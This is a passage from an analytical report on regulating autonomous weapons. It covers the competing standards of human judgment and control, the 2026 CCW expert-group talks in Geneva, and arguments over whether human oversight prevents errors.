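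The ban is weaker protection against unforeseen conditions than it sounds, because users judge beforehand whether a weapon falls under it. The US Army thought it could anticipate what Patriot would do in 2003, and the Jarrett's crew presumably thought the same of their gun. A rule like this excludes weapons that people already have doubts about. It might have kept the Russian drone away from Zaporizhzhia if the drone's makers knew that its navigation was poor. But the people who sent it had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, so a legal duty of caution would probably not have stopped them.

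The ban would also tend to remove weapons that rarely err but whose errors have no known cause, and to allow less accurate weapons that fail only in known conditions such as fog. That is defensible if crews actually switch off the less accurate weapons in those conditions.

It is also unclear what counts as anticipating an effect. In one sense, the maker of the quadcopters tested near Bakhmut anticipated their effect perfectly, but he could not know who would be there. The draft would need to state plainly that this matters.

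### Three standards

#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can come before launch. According to the Lieber Institute, the appropriate level is meant to vary with the system, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A counter-drone gun under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. In March 2026 American diplomats rejected the term "human control" in the UN text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

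The article adds that operators must in practice be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. That goes further than the directive, which does not rule out weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

The wording about good faith would matter a great deal in unforeseen conditions. The commander in the hypothetical case of the allied radar acted in good faith, so the launch would have met the standard. The standard applies only to the decision to launch, and the directive's other rules cover what happens afterwards.

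#### "Meaningful human control"

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the ICRC, civil society groups and many governments use the phrase "meaningful human control". They want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and to allow others only under such control. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November talks, uses the phrase in its title.

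There is no agreement on what "meaningful human control" requires. On a strict reading, someone must be able to notice that the situation has changed and act on it, which would rule out munitions with no communications link to an operator. On a looser reading, setting tight limits before launch is enough. The GGE has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves the same question open. More than 70 states supported one phrase or the other in March 2026.

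*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the older phrase, "meaningful human control", assumes simple machines and micromanagement. It proposes modelling control on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide the rest. Soldiers handle surprises this way because they understand what the commander would have wanted in cases the orders did not cover. A weapon acting on a fixed specification lacks that understanding. The paper itself rates machines "Yes and No" on several principles of mission command.

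#### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The second rule addresses one kind of unforeseen change, in which a target loses its military use after the weapon is launched. An army may use a civilian bus to move troops in the morning and return it to its passengers by the afternoon. A weapon launched against that bus at noon could hit civilians, whereas a tank would still be a military target.

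The two rules would have covered some of the recent drone cases. Propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature, so software that searches for them as targets would be unlawful. The Bakhmut drones would also be unlawful, to the extent that they attacked soldiers on their own.

The rules would do almost nothing to protect friendly forces, because an allied radar is as much a military target as an enemy one, and the Patriots were being used against missiles, which are clearly military. The rules would also limit what armies could do, since troops often travel in ordinary vans and many drone targets are individual soldiers. A weapon that attacked infantry on its own would be illegal even on a part of the front where no civilians remained.

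Part of the ICRC's case does not depend on reliability. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral red line and that better technology cannot fix this, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). On that view, an autonomous anti-personnel weapon would be unacceptable even if it had a perfect test record.

### The talks in Geneva

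The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. The GGE met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The December draft called for users to be able to "adequately" anticipate a weapon's effects, but did not separately require predictability or reliability. Participants complained in January that agreed language on both was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The July draft required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The day before adoption, Peru still praised the wording on the first three, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer ranked with them, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*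 (2026).

None of the four remained in the final version. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, which also lost its reference to ethics. Austria complained the next week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

Leaving out a demand for "adequate" predictability is a moderate loss. With no number attached, the demand would have left as much room for interpretation as the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence" does. One delegate told the group that what matters is enough predictability to inform human judgment, according to a United Nations transcript, and the report keeps something close to that. The group's chair said the report's safeguards depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects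 in different circumstances, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The removal of a paragraph that was in the December draft may matter more. Under that paragraph, states were not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Cuba, New Zealand, the Philippines and Chile regretted its removal. Without it, a state could build and sell a weapon whose use the text forbids.

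The draft's limits on use were more detailed, covering "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A cap on engagements reduces the damage a weapon can do. A gun allowed to attack three targets per activation could attack at most three wrong ones, but it could also engage only three of ten incoming missiles.

In November the convention's members met to decide what to do with the report. By then 76 states favoured negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were members, which made a majority, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to start negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, KPBS reports.

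Under the compromise reached on 21 November, the GGE has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses a softer word than "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept that term, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC regretted the result. The UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

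The American and Russian governments both hold that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that new restrictions are unnecessary. The United States argues that the law of war already demands human judgment where it matters and that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that human control is important but that states should choose its forms, and that these weapons could make attacks less harmful. If each state chooses its own form of control, an international rule would add little to what each army already does about unforeseen conditions.

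Other countries have reservations too. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Even if the GGE agrees on an instrument by 2028, one country could keep it from becoming binding. Until then, national policies apply, including the American directive that the Pentagon is rewriting.

### The argument over oversight in 2026

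Two articles published on the same day in October 2026 show how differently people judge the value of a human decision.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, his snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that letting a machine make the decision would be a mistake. He argues that ground combat depends on reading intent, and that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

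Ramos's own case weakens the argument for human judgment, since several people agreed and were all wrong. It gives better support to the argument for human responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his. No machine could have done that in any sense that matters to a court.

He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places such as high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace. The record supports that exception less than he does, because both Patriot shootdowns happened in controlled airspace and the Jarrett was at sea. His claim that AI cannot judge "structurally" is also stronger than the evidence supports. In the Vals tests, the model that recognised a scene with casualties and still reported a person there had understood the picture.

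Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, starts from the opposite worry, that people will approve whatever the software gives them. His main example is from a CNN story of 18 September. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the intelligence report behind that belief, and the report was "entirely false" about the cargo. Military planes were in the air before anyone found the error, and one of CNN's sources thought the episode had almost started a war.

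CNN's account does not establish how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. It supports Keating's point that having a person in the process guarantees little, since a person wrote or at least signed the report. But people apparently caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, and a boarding leaves time to reconsider, which a missile does not. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts always hid their uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from.

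Keating treats such cases as automation bias, and describes it partly as a rise in the human share of errors as systems become more automated. That share would rise even if people made as many errors as before. If automation cuts the machine's errors from 80 to 5 while people keep making 20, the human share goes from 20% to 80%. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) raises the more practical worry that states may come to treat a program's probabilities as legal judgments.

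Some remedies are changes to the software. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, according to Keating. This addresses stale data directly, which another human approval based on the same stale file would not. The Lieber Institute article recommends backing the flexible American standard with minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

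People who put speed first, such as Hegseth and Montgomery, object that checks can get people killed. American diplomats in Geneva make a related argument, that rigid control could keep operators in manual mode against fast threats. They are right about requiring approval for every shot because, as the 12 seconds show, a ship that waited for a person would sometimes lose its crew.

The objection is much weaker against the other controls. Restarting a Patriot every eight hours or marking a friendly battleship on a gun's map takes no time during an attack. Narrower target descriptions don't slow a crew down, though they may let a real threat through. These measures require work beforehand by people who know where the weapon is going and what else will be there.
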